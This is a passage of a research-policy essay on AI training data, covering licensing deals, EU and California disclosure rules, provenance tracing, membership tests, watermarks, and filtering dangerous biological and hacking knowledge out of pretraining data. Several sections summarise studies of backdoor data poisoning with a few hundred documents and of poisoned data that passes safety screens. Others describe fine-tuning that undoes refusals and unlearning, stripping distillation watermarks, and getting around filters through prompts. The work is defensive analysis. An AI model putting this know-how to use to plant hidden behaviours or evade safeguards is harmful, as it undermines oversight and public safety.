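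The comparison with Llama 1 is only weak evidence that openly licensed text could meet the needs of frontier models, because Llama 1 came out in early 2023 and Comma was far behind Qwen3. The Common Pile has far less text than Qwen3's training set, and reaching 2 trillion tokens already meant repeating some sources many times. Common Corpus, a separate open collection led by PleIAs, has about 2 trillion tokens.

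*MixtureVitae* (2025) narrowed the gap by mixing permissively licensed text with synthetic instructions and reasoning. In tests with models of up to 1.7 billion parameters, it beat the other permissive datasets and came close to DCLM, the filtered web dataset. Its license status is less clear than the Common Pile's because it includes some material that is not openly licensed but that its makers consider low-risk, and text written by models trained on the ordinary web.

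These models show how much a developer loses by going without unlicensed text. A developer that needs a small general-purpose model of 2023 quality can build one without negotiating a single license, so no copyright owner can charge much for its text. A developer competing with today's best models loses far more by giving up unlicensed text. Owners as a group therefore have considerable bargaining power over developers at the frontier, but each owner still has to compete with all the others.

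### What developers pay for

The publicly known license deals are small compared with what AI companies spend on computing. Press reports in 2024 put Google's agreement with the discussion site Reddit at about $60 million a year and OpenAI's with News Corp at more than $250 million over five years. In 2025, The New York Times agreed to license its articles to Amazon for a reported $20 million to $25 million a year. In 2024, HarperCollins offered authors $2,500 per book for a three-year license to an AI company, and would itself receive the same amount.

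Such prices are poor evidence of what training data is worth, because they can include protection from a lawsuit, and the news deals also let the AI company show current articles in its answers. Showing current articles is probably the safer source of income for publishers, because a model needs fresh reports however efficiently it learns, and has to look them up again when a story changes. If the EU's judges follow Szpunar, publishers will also have a stronger legal claim over those answers than over training.

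Spending on expert work is larger and has grown quickly. Surge AI, which supplies human-made training data, reportedly earned more than $1 billion in 2024. Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers and other professionals to write and grade tasks, said in October 2025 that it was paying them over $1.5 million a day, or about $550 million a year. That is more than 20 times the reported value of the Times deal. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion over the following year on practice environments for reinforcement learning.

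These figures fit the prediction that efficient learning shifts spending from bulk text to scarce expertise, but they don't prove it. AI companies' revenue also grew, and reinforcement learning created an almost entirely new demand for tasks and graders. Patel's estimate that each skill takes hundreds of experts suggests that companies buy so much expert work because their models learn from it inefficiently. If a model could learn a skill from three experts, companies might pay each expert more but spend less in total, unless they used the savings to teach many more skills.

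Experts also have a different kind of power than publishers do. A lawyer who writes grading criteria for a data company usually gives up the rights to them and has no say in how many models later train on them, but can still refuse the next assignment. That refusal matters for as long as models need people to teach them new skills, while a private archive keeps its value only until someone leaks it, sells it or finds a good enough substitute.

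## Rules on disclosing and tracing training data

A disclosure rule, unlike an owner's refusal to license, can work even when text is plentiful. It works only if developers record where their data came from and someone can check the record. Both remain possible when models learn more efficiently, but efficiency changes which data matters most. Lawmakers wrote the current rules with huge web crawls in mind, and those rules can miss a small dataset that has a large effect.

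### The European Union's public summary

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form they must fill in, which covers every stage of training. Developers who give their models away must complete the form too.

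Developers report the total amount of text in one of three ranges, the highest being more than 10 trillion tokens. They don't have to reveal the proportions of the mixture. The other details depend on the source:

| Source of the data | What the developer must publish |
|---|---|
| Free public datasets | The name of each dataset that makes up over 3 percent of the public data of its type, such as text or images, and a general description of the rest |
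| Web pages the developer crawled | The top 10 percent of domain names, ranked by the amount of content taken |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether any licenses exist, and for which types of data |
| Other private datasets | Names only if they are already publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Synthetic data | The names of the models that generated it, if they are on the market, and information about any others |
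| Commissioned expert work and other sources | A description in words |

Small and medium-sized companies can list fewer domains, either the top 5 percent or 1,000, whichever is lower.

The section on synthetic data could reveal distillation, since a developer has to name the teacher model. It is less useful to an author whose work a model has rephrased, because the developer must name that model but the section has no field for the original documents. The documents' domains might still appear in the list of crawled sites if the Commission decides that training on a rephrased page counts as using the page.

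The duty has applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2, 2027. The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce it on August 2, 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus took effect six days earlier. It postponed some of the AI Act's other deadlines, according to Stephenson Harwood's *Neural Network* (2026), but enforcement of the summary requirement began on schedule. The AI Office checks whether a developer has completed the form properly, but not whether a particular book or article was in the training data.

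### What developers have filed in Europe

Few developers published the required summary of their training content before the AI Office could fine them. For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026), Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched exhaustively and had found only five summaries by January 12, 2026, none from a major developer. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* is dated July 29, 2026, four days before enforcement began.

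The AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, where two of those three researchers work, keeps a public list of training data summaries. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, the lab complains that even published summaries, including those of Google, Anthropic and Mistral, are very hard to find. On its website, *GPAI Training Transparency*, the lab now scores 80 summaries and cites a Euractiv report that the AI Office is investigating compliance.

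The threat of fines has therefore produced more documents, but not necessarily more information. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is seven pages long and names one public dataset, the web archive Common Crawl. The form calls for a list of domain names, but OpenAI gives types of site, such as patent repositories, legal resources and "region-specific portals". On the question of whether it has licensing agreements, OpenAI left the yes and no boxes unticked and added a third box marked "Other".

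OpenAI could be correct to name only Common Crawl for text, because that archive is so large that other public datasets may each fall below 3 percent. But OpenAI says it also used public datasets of images, audio and video, and it names none of them, which is harder to explain. If no public image dataset exceeded 3 percent of the total, there must have been at least 34 of them, since 33 datasets of 3 percent each make up only 99 percent. The same arithmetic applies to audio and to video.

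The summary also says the crawled data dates from about March 2013, although OpenAI was founded in 2015 and told California that it started collecting data in about 2018. Neither filing explains the difference. On synthetic data, OpenAI names three of its own models but refers to the others only as "specialized internal and third-party models."

### California's AB 2013

California's law, AB 2013, has required developers to publish a "high-level summary" of their training datasets since January 1, 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) lists the twelve topics the summary must cover. They include the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, whether the developer bought or licensed the data, and whether it used synthetic data.

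California's AB 2013 covers more developers than the European rule, because it has no size threshold and applies to anyone who substantially modifies a model that Californians can use. Popular AI (2026) notes in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* that fine-tuning can count as a substantial modification. The law sets no penalties, so the state would probably have to sue under its general unfair competition law.

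The California filings are even less specific than the European ones. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* is less than a page long, covers all the company's systems together and names no dataset. It gives the amount of data as "trillions of tokens". Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) lists datasets made with "synthetic distilled data" among its sources. When Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling, a model trained on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video, the programmer Simon Willison found almost nothing of interest in its data documentation. The law firm Goodwin (2026) expected smaller developers to model their filings on those of OpenAI and Anthropic, so the first vague summaries may have set the standard for later ones.

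Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop California from enforcing the law against it, arguing that the state was forcing the company to speak and to give away trade secrets. On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. He reasoned that customers could use the information to compare products, for example by checking whether a model was trained on medical data. But he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on free speech. A federal appeals court heard xAI's appeal on November 18, and one judge asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. Popular AI reports that the court had not published a decision by November 28.

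Another California bill, AB 412, would require more detail by making developers identify the copyrighted works they used. Techdirt's *California’s AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026) objects that this information often does not exist. A developer can log the address of every page it copies, but a web page rarely shows who owns each text and picture on it. For data collected years ago, even the addresses may be missing.

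### How a thousand examples escape notice

A developer might train on 10 trillion tokens and add 1,000 worked solutions of 5,000 tokens each. The solutions would total 5 million tokens, or one in every 2 million. They could still be important, since a set of that size nearly doubled a model's score in the *s1* experiment.

If all the text comes from public datasets, the European threshold of 3 percent is 300 billion tokens. The set of solutions would have to be 60,000 times larger before the developer had to name it.

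The rule on web domains can cover much smaller sources, because it ranks sites instead of setting a minimum share. Suppose the developer crawled all 10 trillion tokens from 50 million domains, an average of 200,000 tokens each. A single site with all 1,000 solutions would have 25 times the average and might well be among the 5 million domains on the list. A reader would see its name, but nothing to distinguish it from millions of others. If each solution came from a different site, most of those sites would probably not appear. A small company would list only 1,000 domains in either case.

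A developer who trains someone else's finished model on the solutions may not have to publish anything in Europe. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally takes on the developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training. The *s1* fine-tuning used far less than that. The same guidelines generally treat a model as general-purpose only if its training took more than 10^23 operations. Training the SYNTH model with 594 million parameters took less than 1 percent of that, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token.

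Efficient learning makes these gaps more important, because less data is needed to produce a given effect. A percentage threshold partly adjusts for this if developers train on less data. In a training set of 100 million tokens, the 1,000 solutions would make up 5 percent, and the developer would have to name them if they came from a public dataset. But a leading developer is more likely to keep training on trillions of tokens and use the better methods to improve its models. The threshold would then stay the same in tokens, while smaller and smaller datasets would have effects large enough to be worth reporting.

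### Small datasets with large effects

Data poisoning, in which someone puts harmful material in a training set, can work with very little text. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. About 250 documents were enough to plant a hidden behavior in models of every size they tested, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, those documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training tokens.

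A rule based on shares of the data will miss this kind of attack more easily as datasets grow. If 250 documents were also enough in a training set of 10 trillion tokens, they would make up about one token in 24 million. That is an extrapolation. The planted behavior was also simple and fairly harmless, and more complicated behaviors might take more documents or might not survive later training.

Inspecting the documents may not help either. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a teacher model a trait, such as a liking for a certain animal, and trained a student model on teacher output unrelated to that trait. The student often picked up the trait, even after the researchers had removed every visible reference to it. The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student came from different original models.

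Two studies from late 2026 suggest that inspectors could miss harmful training data. Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a small research model misaligned. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke and colleagues found, also using small models, that poisoned data with little effect by itself can create a hidden behavior once clean data is added. An inspector who approves each dataset separately could therefore approve a harmful combination.

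These results make provenance more useful. If nobody can recognize a harmful dataset by reading it, its origin may be the best available warning. An investigator who knows which model wrote the data can test that model for unwanted traits and find out whether it shares an ancestor with the student. The European form already requires the names of models that generated synthetic data. OpenAI does not name its "specialized internal and third-party models", so outsiders cannot test them.

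### How reliable tracing tools are

**Dataset records** depend on people filling them in correctly, and many are missing or wrong. The Data Provenance Initiative audited more than 1,800 text datasets in 2023. On popular hosting sites, license information was missing for more than 70 percent of datasets, and more than half of the license labels were wrong. Records for finished models are also often missing. Blankvoort and colleagues cite a study of the model-sharing site Hugging Face in which only 44.2 percent of models had a model card, the standard document describing a model and its training.

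An owner who doesn't trust the records can put a marker string in a document. This works well if developers cooperate, because a computer can find an exact string in any amount of text. Hausenloy and colleagues add that markers take fewer resources than statistical methods that trace a model's output back to its training data. But cooperation can fail by accident. BIG-bench, a large collection of test questions for language models, has a marker in its files so that developers can leave them out. OpenAI reported in 2023 that parts of BIG-bench had still got into GPT-4's training data by mistake.

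Without cooperation, the owner has to find signs of the marker in the finished model, which requires the marker to have appeared many times in the training data. In *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, Wei, Wang and Jia (2024) could reliably detect random-looking strings in BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, if the strings had occurred at least 90 times in its training data. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) did worse with a smaller model in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*. They could not detect medium-length invented sentences that appeared 100 times. For longer ones that appeared 1,000 times, their test ranked a text from the training data above one from outside it 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

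Repeated markers are also easy to lose. Developers routinely remove duplicates from web text, and a model that rephrases a page will probably drop a meaningless string.

**Membership tests** check whether a model was trained on a given piece of ordinary text, without relying on markers. They work because a model tends to predict text it has trained on slightly better than similar new text. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) tried several such tests on models with up to 12 billion parameters and found that most barely beat guessing. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes and colleagues, 2025) used far more computing power, but its scores stayed below 0.7 under realistic conditions, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

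A score of 0.7 is too low to justify accusing a developer of training on a text. If the test's results for used and unused texts follow bell curves of the same width, a threshold that wrongly flags 1 in 100 unused texts would catch only about 6 in 100 used ones.

Owners of many texts have a better chance of showing that a model was trained on them, because weak evidence from each text adds up. *LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) describes a test that combines this evidence. In the paper's experiments, the test correctly distinguished the parts of a well-known dataset that had been used for training from those that hadn't, with no false positives. The test only works if the owner has similar texts that the developer has certainly never seen. A newspaper might have unpublished drafts, but an illustrator with one drawing online has little to compare it with.

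More efficient learning could make membership tests stronger or weaker. Duan and colleagues found that their tests worked better when a model had trained on the same text for more epochs. A developer that makes up for scarce text by repeating it many times may therefore leave clearer traces. But the strong weight decay that makes such repetition worthwhile should also make the traces fainter.

**Watermarks** can help AI companies find out whether someone has distilled their models. The company slightly changes how its model chooses words, in a pattern that only someone with a secret key can detect. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) found that a student model trained on the watermarked text picks up the pattern. They could detect it when only 5 percent of the student's fine-tuning text was watermarked, with less than a 1 in 100,000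 chance of a false alarm.

That is much better than any membership test, and detection gets easier as the watermarked share of the fine-tuning data grows. Detection would be easy if a student were fine-tuned only on a teacher's answers, but hard if the same answers were scattered through a pretraining set. The result assumes that the distiller does nothing to hide the source. *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) showed that a distiller can remove the inherited pattern and keep the benefit of the distillation. Watermarks are therefore most likely to expose developers who are careless or don't know about them.

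### What an auditor could check

Since tests on finished models are unreliable, a regulator who wants to find a small dataset needs access to the training data. Public disclosure is a poor way to provide it. In its appeal, xAI argues that even a partial list of sources would show rivals what to collect. Efficient learning strengthens this objection, because if a rival can get most of the benefit from a thousand well-chosen examples, knowing where they came from is very useful.

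Hausenloy and colleagues propose that developers report to an outside evaluator in confidence, which would avoid this problem. To spare small companies, the requirement would at first cover only developers that spend more than a certain amount on training. It would therefore miss people who cheaply add a dangerous skill to an existing model, but it would still cover the companies whose models they start from.

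An evaluator's chance of finding a small dataset depends heavily on how the developer organizes its records. Suppose the training data has 10 trillion tokens divided into 10 billion documents, and the evaluator is looking for 1,000 of them. An evaluator who reads a million documents at random has less than a 10 percent chance of seeing even one, and would have to read about 30 million for a 95 percent chance. If the developer instead keeps a separate record of its fine-tuning data, and the 1,000 documents are among 100,000 there, reading about 300 at random gives the same 95 percent chance.

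Greater efficiency could also make it far easier to record the source, date and license of every document, because a developer might need only 10 billion tokens instead of 10 trillion. Complete records are already practical for fine-tuning data, so a regulator could require them for that stage, however small each dataset is. The evaluator would still have to recognize harmful documents, and the work on hidden traits suggests that reading them may not be enough. The record would also have to show which person or model wrote each document.

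A dishonest developer could leave out the 1,000 documents. Hausenloy and colleagues mention a possible remedy called proof of training data, in which the developer shows that a model came from the data it declared. In one version, the developer gives an evaluator its data, its code and copies of the model saved during training, and the evaluator reruns parts of the training to check whether the results match. This requires the developer's cooperation and a lot of computing power. It also doesn't cover someone who downloads the published model and fine-tunes it in private.

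## Removing dangerous material from training data

Filtering can make it harder to privately add a dangerous skill to a downloaded model, because a model that never saw material on the subject has to learn it from scratch.

### Why missing knowledge can outlast a refusal

Most developers rely on refusals. A model picks up dangerous knowledge in pretraining, and later training teaches it to decline harmful requests, but the knowledge stays in its parameters. Users can sometimes reach it with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around the refusal. Anyone who has the parameters can remove the refusal with some fine-tuning.

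Unlearning methods try to erase dangerous knowledge from a finished model, but the knowledge tends to come back. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report that fine-tuning for several hundred steps (parameter updates) or fewer consistently undoes protections added after pretraining. They suggest that such methods rarely change a model deeply enough to alter its underlying knowledge.

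Further training cannot recover knowledge that a model never had. A thousand worked solutions were enough to improve Qwen's mathematics only because Qwen already knew the mathematics. The same number of examples should help much less if a model never learned the subject.

### How developers build a filter

A pretraining dataset has at least hundreds of millions of documents, so a filter has to dispose of most of them cheaply. A typical one has three stages:

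1. A program searches every document for words associated with the subject. Documents with few or none of them stay in the dataset.
2. A classifier, usually a small language model, reads the remaining documents and estimates how likely each is to contain dangerous knowledge.
3. The developer removes the documents that score above a chosen threshold.

The first stage of O'Brien and colleagues' filtering pipeline cleared about 92 percent of pretraining documents. The classifier that checked the rest used less than 1 percent as much computing power as training the model.

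A stricter filtering threshold catches more dangerous text but also discards more harmless biology. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, removing 8.4 percent of 500 billion tokens increases the average loss only slightly, by less than 0.004. The filter mainly weakens the model in subjects close to the dangerous material, because most of the discarded documents are about science.

Filters can be more precise if they remove parts of documents rather than whole ones. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained a classifier to label individual tokens, so a filter could remove two sentences about an infection from a news story and keep the rest. For the same loss of medical ability, their models kept more of their ability in biology than models trained without the flagged documents.

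Developers say little about the filters they use. OpenAI has said that it filtered the pretraining data of its open model for harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge. Stella Biderman, a researcher on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that AI companies are "incredibly secretive" about pretraining (*Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons*, 2025). Some filters don't address dangerous abilities. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual content and personal information, and leaves filters for individual harms to future work.

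### How filtered models perform in tests

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, some on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. They tested them on a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer gives 46 percent correct, and the unfiltered model scored only about 50 percent, so the researchers dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. In a second test, the models never saw the options together, so they couldn't compare them.

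The filtered models did no better than chance on that second test, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall. They scored lower than the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice test, though an unlearning method called circuit breaking lowered the score further.

The filtered models resisted retraining much better than models that had undergone unlearning. They still knew much less about the removed subject than the unfiltered model after about 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of fine-tuning on papers about it, over ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid even circuit breaking, but it gave the filtered models none of the missing knowledge.

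The 300 million tokens are roughly 1/1,800 of the number used in pretraining. They come from two passes over the same papers, so the amount of distinct text was about half that. The retraining took about 17 hours on two processors. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run a hundred steps could probably run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect good data to be harder to get than computing time.

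Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic found a smaller effect in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, after removing documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on questions about these weapons fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Guessing would score 25 percent, so the filter removed a third of the model's accuracy above chance. Tests of general knowledge, code and prose showed no significant loss. The researchers did not test whether fine-tuning would restore the lost knowledge.

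The Anthropic study also shows how hard it is to judge a filter in advance. A large model given written instructions was the best of the six classifiers at sorting artificial test documents. But when the researchers used it to double-check a smaller classifier's choices, the model trained on the filtered data ended up with slightly more knowledge of weapons than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that real web pages differ too much from the artificial documents.

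Rathi and Radford ran the largest comparison across model sizes, training models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed medical tokens from the training data. Their biggest filtered model scored close to chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in most other subjects. It predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole documents instead of tokens, the fraction was about one-thirtieth.

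The figure of 7,000 is less certain than the figure of 30. If computing power grows with the square of model size, the largest model used about 870 times as much as the smallest, so a factor of 7,000 means extending the trend to models smaller than any in the study. The direction of the trend is clearer, because the filtered model fell further behind the unfiltered one at each larger size.

Rathi and Radford found a similar ranking when they retrained the 1.8-billion-parameter model to the level of the unfiltered one. This took 13 times as many tokens after token filtering as after unlearning, but only 1.5 times as many after document filtering. The protection that document filtering adds may therefore depend a great deal on the unlearning method used for comparison. This is the kind of filtering that O'Brien and colleagues and Anthropic tested.

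Removing a dangerous subject from training data doesn't necessarily stop a model from learning to recognize and refuse questions about it. After training to refuse medical questions, the token-filtered model refused them twice as often as the unfiltered one and still answered ordinary questions. The document-filtered model, however, refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

All three studies concern factual knowledge. Filtering has worked less well against tendencies such as insulting people. O'Brien and colleagues cite two studies in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to prompt into giving harmful answers. They suggest that precise facts come from a few documents, while a model needs no special knowledge to be rude.

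### Hacking ability in Kimi K3.1 Pro

A skill may be harder to filter than a body of facts. Moonshot tried to filter one out of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with nearly 3 trillion parameters that it released openly in late 2026. Maier (2026) reports that Moonshot noticed the model getting better at exploiting software flaws during training, although nobody had set out to teach it this. The company traced the improvement to security material in the mid-training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the general programming work.

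Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the removal. Its test gives a model the source code of real software with a known flaw, and three attempts to break in. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results for other models too:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, released version | 81.0% |
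| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |

The removal doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 percent of tasks, but canceled only a sixth of its improvement over Kimi K3. The difference would matter little to an attacker who can try again or move on to another target.

At least three things could explain why so much of the ability survived. The filter may have missed relevant material. The model's general programming ability may have carried over to exploiting flaws, since finding a flaw takes much of the same skill whether the aim is to fix it or to attack it. Or the model may have learned the material before the filter was applied. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with further training, so filtering the data for the added stages could not remove what K3 had learned in pretraining.

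The published comparison is not enough to tell these reasons apart. The second is plausible, because Moonshot kept general programming tasks in the later stages and the score still rose by 48 points over K3. If those tasks contributed to the rise, removing them too would have lowered the score further, but few programmers would want the resulting model.

K3's own low score may be due to accidental filtering of its training data. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Moonshot trained K3 largely on answers from Claude, which blocks advanced hacking requests, so the answers contained little about exploiting software. If so, the missing material held K3 back only until Moonshot trained it further.

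*Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) quotes the company as aiming not to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" with open models, which is a more modest goal than making the model harmless. Moonshot met that goal by its own test, because DeepSeek's open model scored higher. But the availability of DeepSeek's model also limits what the filter can achieve, since anyone who wants the missing 9.5 points can get about half of them by downloading that model instead.

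### The cost of relearning

A filter protects a model only to the extent that relearning the removed material is expensive. In a simple form:

Cost of relearning = (tokens needed ÷ data-efficiency multiplier) × price per token + cost of computing

Suppose someone needs documents worth $200,000 and $100 of computing to restore a missing ability. These numbers are invented, though O'Brien and colleagues note that the harmless papers and test questions they used cost more than $200,000 to assemble. A learning method with a multiplier of 10 would cut the cost of the documents to $20,000. Even if it took 20 times as much computing, which would add $1,900, the total would fall from $200,100 to $22,000. The same filter would have lost almost 90 percent of its value.

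The experiments above measured protection only against ordinary fine-tuning. A model that withstands fine-tuning on 300 million tokens today might relearn the removed material from a small fraction of that with a better method. Rathi and Radford also found that, after either filtering or unlearning, larger models needed fewer tokens to recover relative to the amount of pretraining. Protection from unlearning weakened faster as models grew. The total number of tokens needed to recover may still rise with model size, because larger models also need more pretraining.

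A sample-efficient model can learn a dangerous subject from the material a filter misses, without any retraining. GPT-2's developers trained it on English web pages, some of which quoted a little French, and Rathi and Radford recall that the model picked up some basic French. If a dataset contains 1 billion tokens on a dangerous subject and a filter catches 99 percent of them, 10 million remain. That is too little if a model needs 50 million to learn the subject. But a model that is 10 times as sample-efficient needs only 5 million, so the filter would have to catch more than 99.5 percent.

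Developers can respond with a stricter filter. Better sample efficiency makes this easier, because a developer can discard more text if the model learns more from each token. Rathi and Radford showed that even an inaccurate classifier can filter effectively if the developer sets a low threshold for removal and uses enough computing power. A stricter filter still can't remove what it fails to recognize, such as the harmful data that passed a safety screen in Anthropic's later experiment.

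A model may also infer what the filter removed, as in the earlier example of working out a rocket from two textbooks. Rathi and Radford point out that some text improves a model's performance on a subject without containing any knowledge of it. A classifier that looks for the subject will miss such text. This problem grows as models get better at reasoning, whether or not they also learn from less data.

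The simplest way to get around data filtering is to put the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer only with the right scientific abstract. When given the abstract, models trained on filtered data answered about as well as the model trained on unfiltered data. A model with a search tool can find such documents by itself, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of AI safety methods, lists this as a limit of every safeguard that works through training.

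O'Brien and colleagues reply that if dangerous information is easy to look up, a person could find it without the model. This is a good answer for a single fact, but it is weaker when the hard part is finding, understanding and combining twenty papers, because a capable model could do that for someone who could not.

### Biological data that only a laboratory can supply

Relearning is hardest when the necessary data is hard to obtain. A model can rephrase a textbook or invent a programming exercise, but it cannot produce a laboratory measurement that nobody has made. If a dangerous ability depends on such measurements, a more efficient learner needs fewer of them but still needs some, and whoever holds them can refuse to share them.

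Evo 2, a model from the Arc Institute and its partners, learns from DNA sequences as a language model learns from text. Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes people, animals and plants, even though these genomes were already public. They kept the genomes of viruses that infect bacteria. Later work found that further training can partly undo the exclusion.

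The exclusion still keeps the model from having the ability at release, and anyone who wants to add it has to do the work themselves. But a public database makes that work fairly easy, since the missing sequences are free to download. Filtering the training data and controlling access to the source would work better together, because the filter keeps the knowledge out of the released model and the access control makes it harder to put back.

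Some biosecurity researchers have proposed sorting biological data into tiers, much like laboratory safety levels. Most data would stay open to everyone. To use the small part that could most help a model acquire dangerous abilities, researchers would have to show who they are and why they need it, and for the highest tiers they might have to work on secured computers.

Tiered access works much better for new data than for old data. Nobody can withdraw sequences that thousands of laboratories have copied, but a funder can set terms for an experiment before it begins. Tiers also hinder legitimate science. The restricted measurements may help researchers design vaccines, and a scientist in a poor country may find it harder to get approval to use them. The people who set the tiers also have to guess which data future models will find useful.

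More efficient learning makes the tiers harder to choose, because each tier would have to cover smaller datasets. A leak of a thousand measurements does little harm if a model needs a million, but it is enough for a model that needs only a thousand. Smaller datasets are also easier to copy and harder to notice.

A model trained on restricted data may also need to be restricted. *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models* (2026) examines whether a user who can only prompt Evo 2 and read its output can recover sequences it trained on. If users could recover any restricted sequences this way, they would obtain them without the approval the tier requires.

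### Closed models and combined safeguards

A developer that keeps its model's parameters private can limit retraining by not offering fine-tuning or by inspecting the data that customers submit. How easily the model can relearn the removed material then matters mainly if someone steals the parameters. Filtering is still useful because the safeguards on a closed model's inputs and outputs sometimes fail, and a user who gets past them can extract less dangerous material from a filtered model than from an unfiltered one.

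Closed models also allow a form of tiered access after training. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could filter sensitive knowledge out of its model and keep it in a separate database that the model can consult only for trusted users. A filtered model can still use sensitive information placed in its prompt, which is usually a weakness but here lets a vaccine researcher get full answers that a stranger using the same model would not. This depends on the company's identity checks, and customers accused of distilling Claude have repeatedly got past such checks.

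For open models, O'Brien and colleagues combined filtering with circuit breaking. Filtering holds up better against retraining, while circuit breaking stops a model from using dangerous information in its prompt. Models with both resisted several kinds of attack better than models with only one. No model resisted an attacker who fine-tuned it and also supplied the information.

The researchers also tried teaching models false information about the removed subject, hoping to make relearning harder, but it didn't work. Fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because even false biology helped them guess the answers.

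Since a determined attacker can eventually restore the missing knowledge, the main benefit of filtering an open model's training data is delay. The length of the delay depends on how fast data efficiency improves. Suppose an attacker can afford only a tenth of the documents that relearning now takes. If data efficiency improves by 11 percent a year, as the conversion from Patel and Han's experiment suggests for pretraining recipes, the attacker is delayed by about 22 years. If it doubles every year, the delay is a little over three years. A cheaper source of documents would shorten both periods.

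Even a three-year delay could help people who patch software or prepare for epidemics, but it would end as soon as another developer released an equally capable open model without filtering out the same material.

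## Past cases in which less data came to be enough

Earlier shortages of data give some idea of how long this kind of protection lasts. In board games, voice cloning and image generation, tasks that once required a large collection of human data came to need little or none. Data for driving and robotics, however, remained scarce for years. Better technology has also weakened government controls on computing power and uranium enrichment.

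### Go without human games

DeepMind first trained AlphaGo, its program for the board game Go, to imitate human players, using 28.4 million positions from about 160,000 games between strong amateurs. It then improved the program by having it play against itself. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. The amateur games came from a public server, so nobody was using them as a data control, but a developer could not have copied the method without a similar archive.

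By October 2017 the archive was unnecessary. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe AlphaGo Zero, which started with random moves and trained only on games against itself:

1. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue. This usually finds a better move than its neural network would choose alone.
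2. At the end of the game, the program applies the rules to determine the winner.
3. Training adjusts the network to predict both the moves that the search favored and the winner.
4. The improved network makes the next round of searches stronger.

After three days of training and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. The researchers also trained the same type of network on the human games. That network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day.

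AlphaGo Zero replaced human data with computing power, playing about 30 times as many games as the human archive contained. This worked because a computer can use the rules of Go to determine, with very little computation, what position follows a move and who has won. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) extended the method to two more games with exact rules, and language models now practice programming in a similar way. Chips became the scarce input instead of human data. Facebook used about 2,000 graphics processors to reproduce the Go result.

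Silver and Hassabis suggested in *AlphaGo Zero* (2017) that similar techniques might work for protein folding. DeepMind made a breakthrough there in 2020, but its AlphaFold 2 learned from about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had measured over decades. Those measurements remained essential because no set of rules lets a computer check a predicted structure with little computation.

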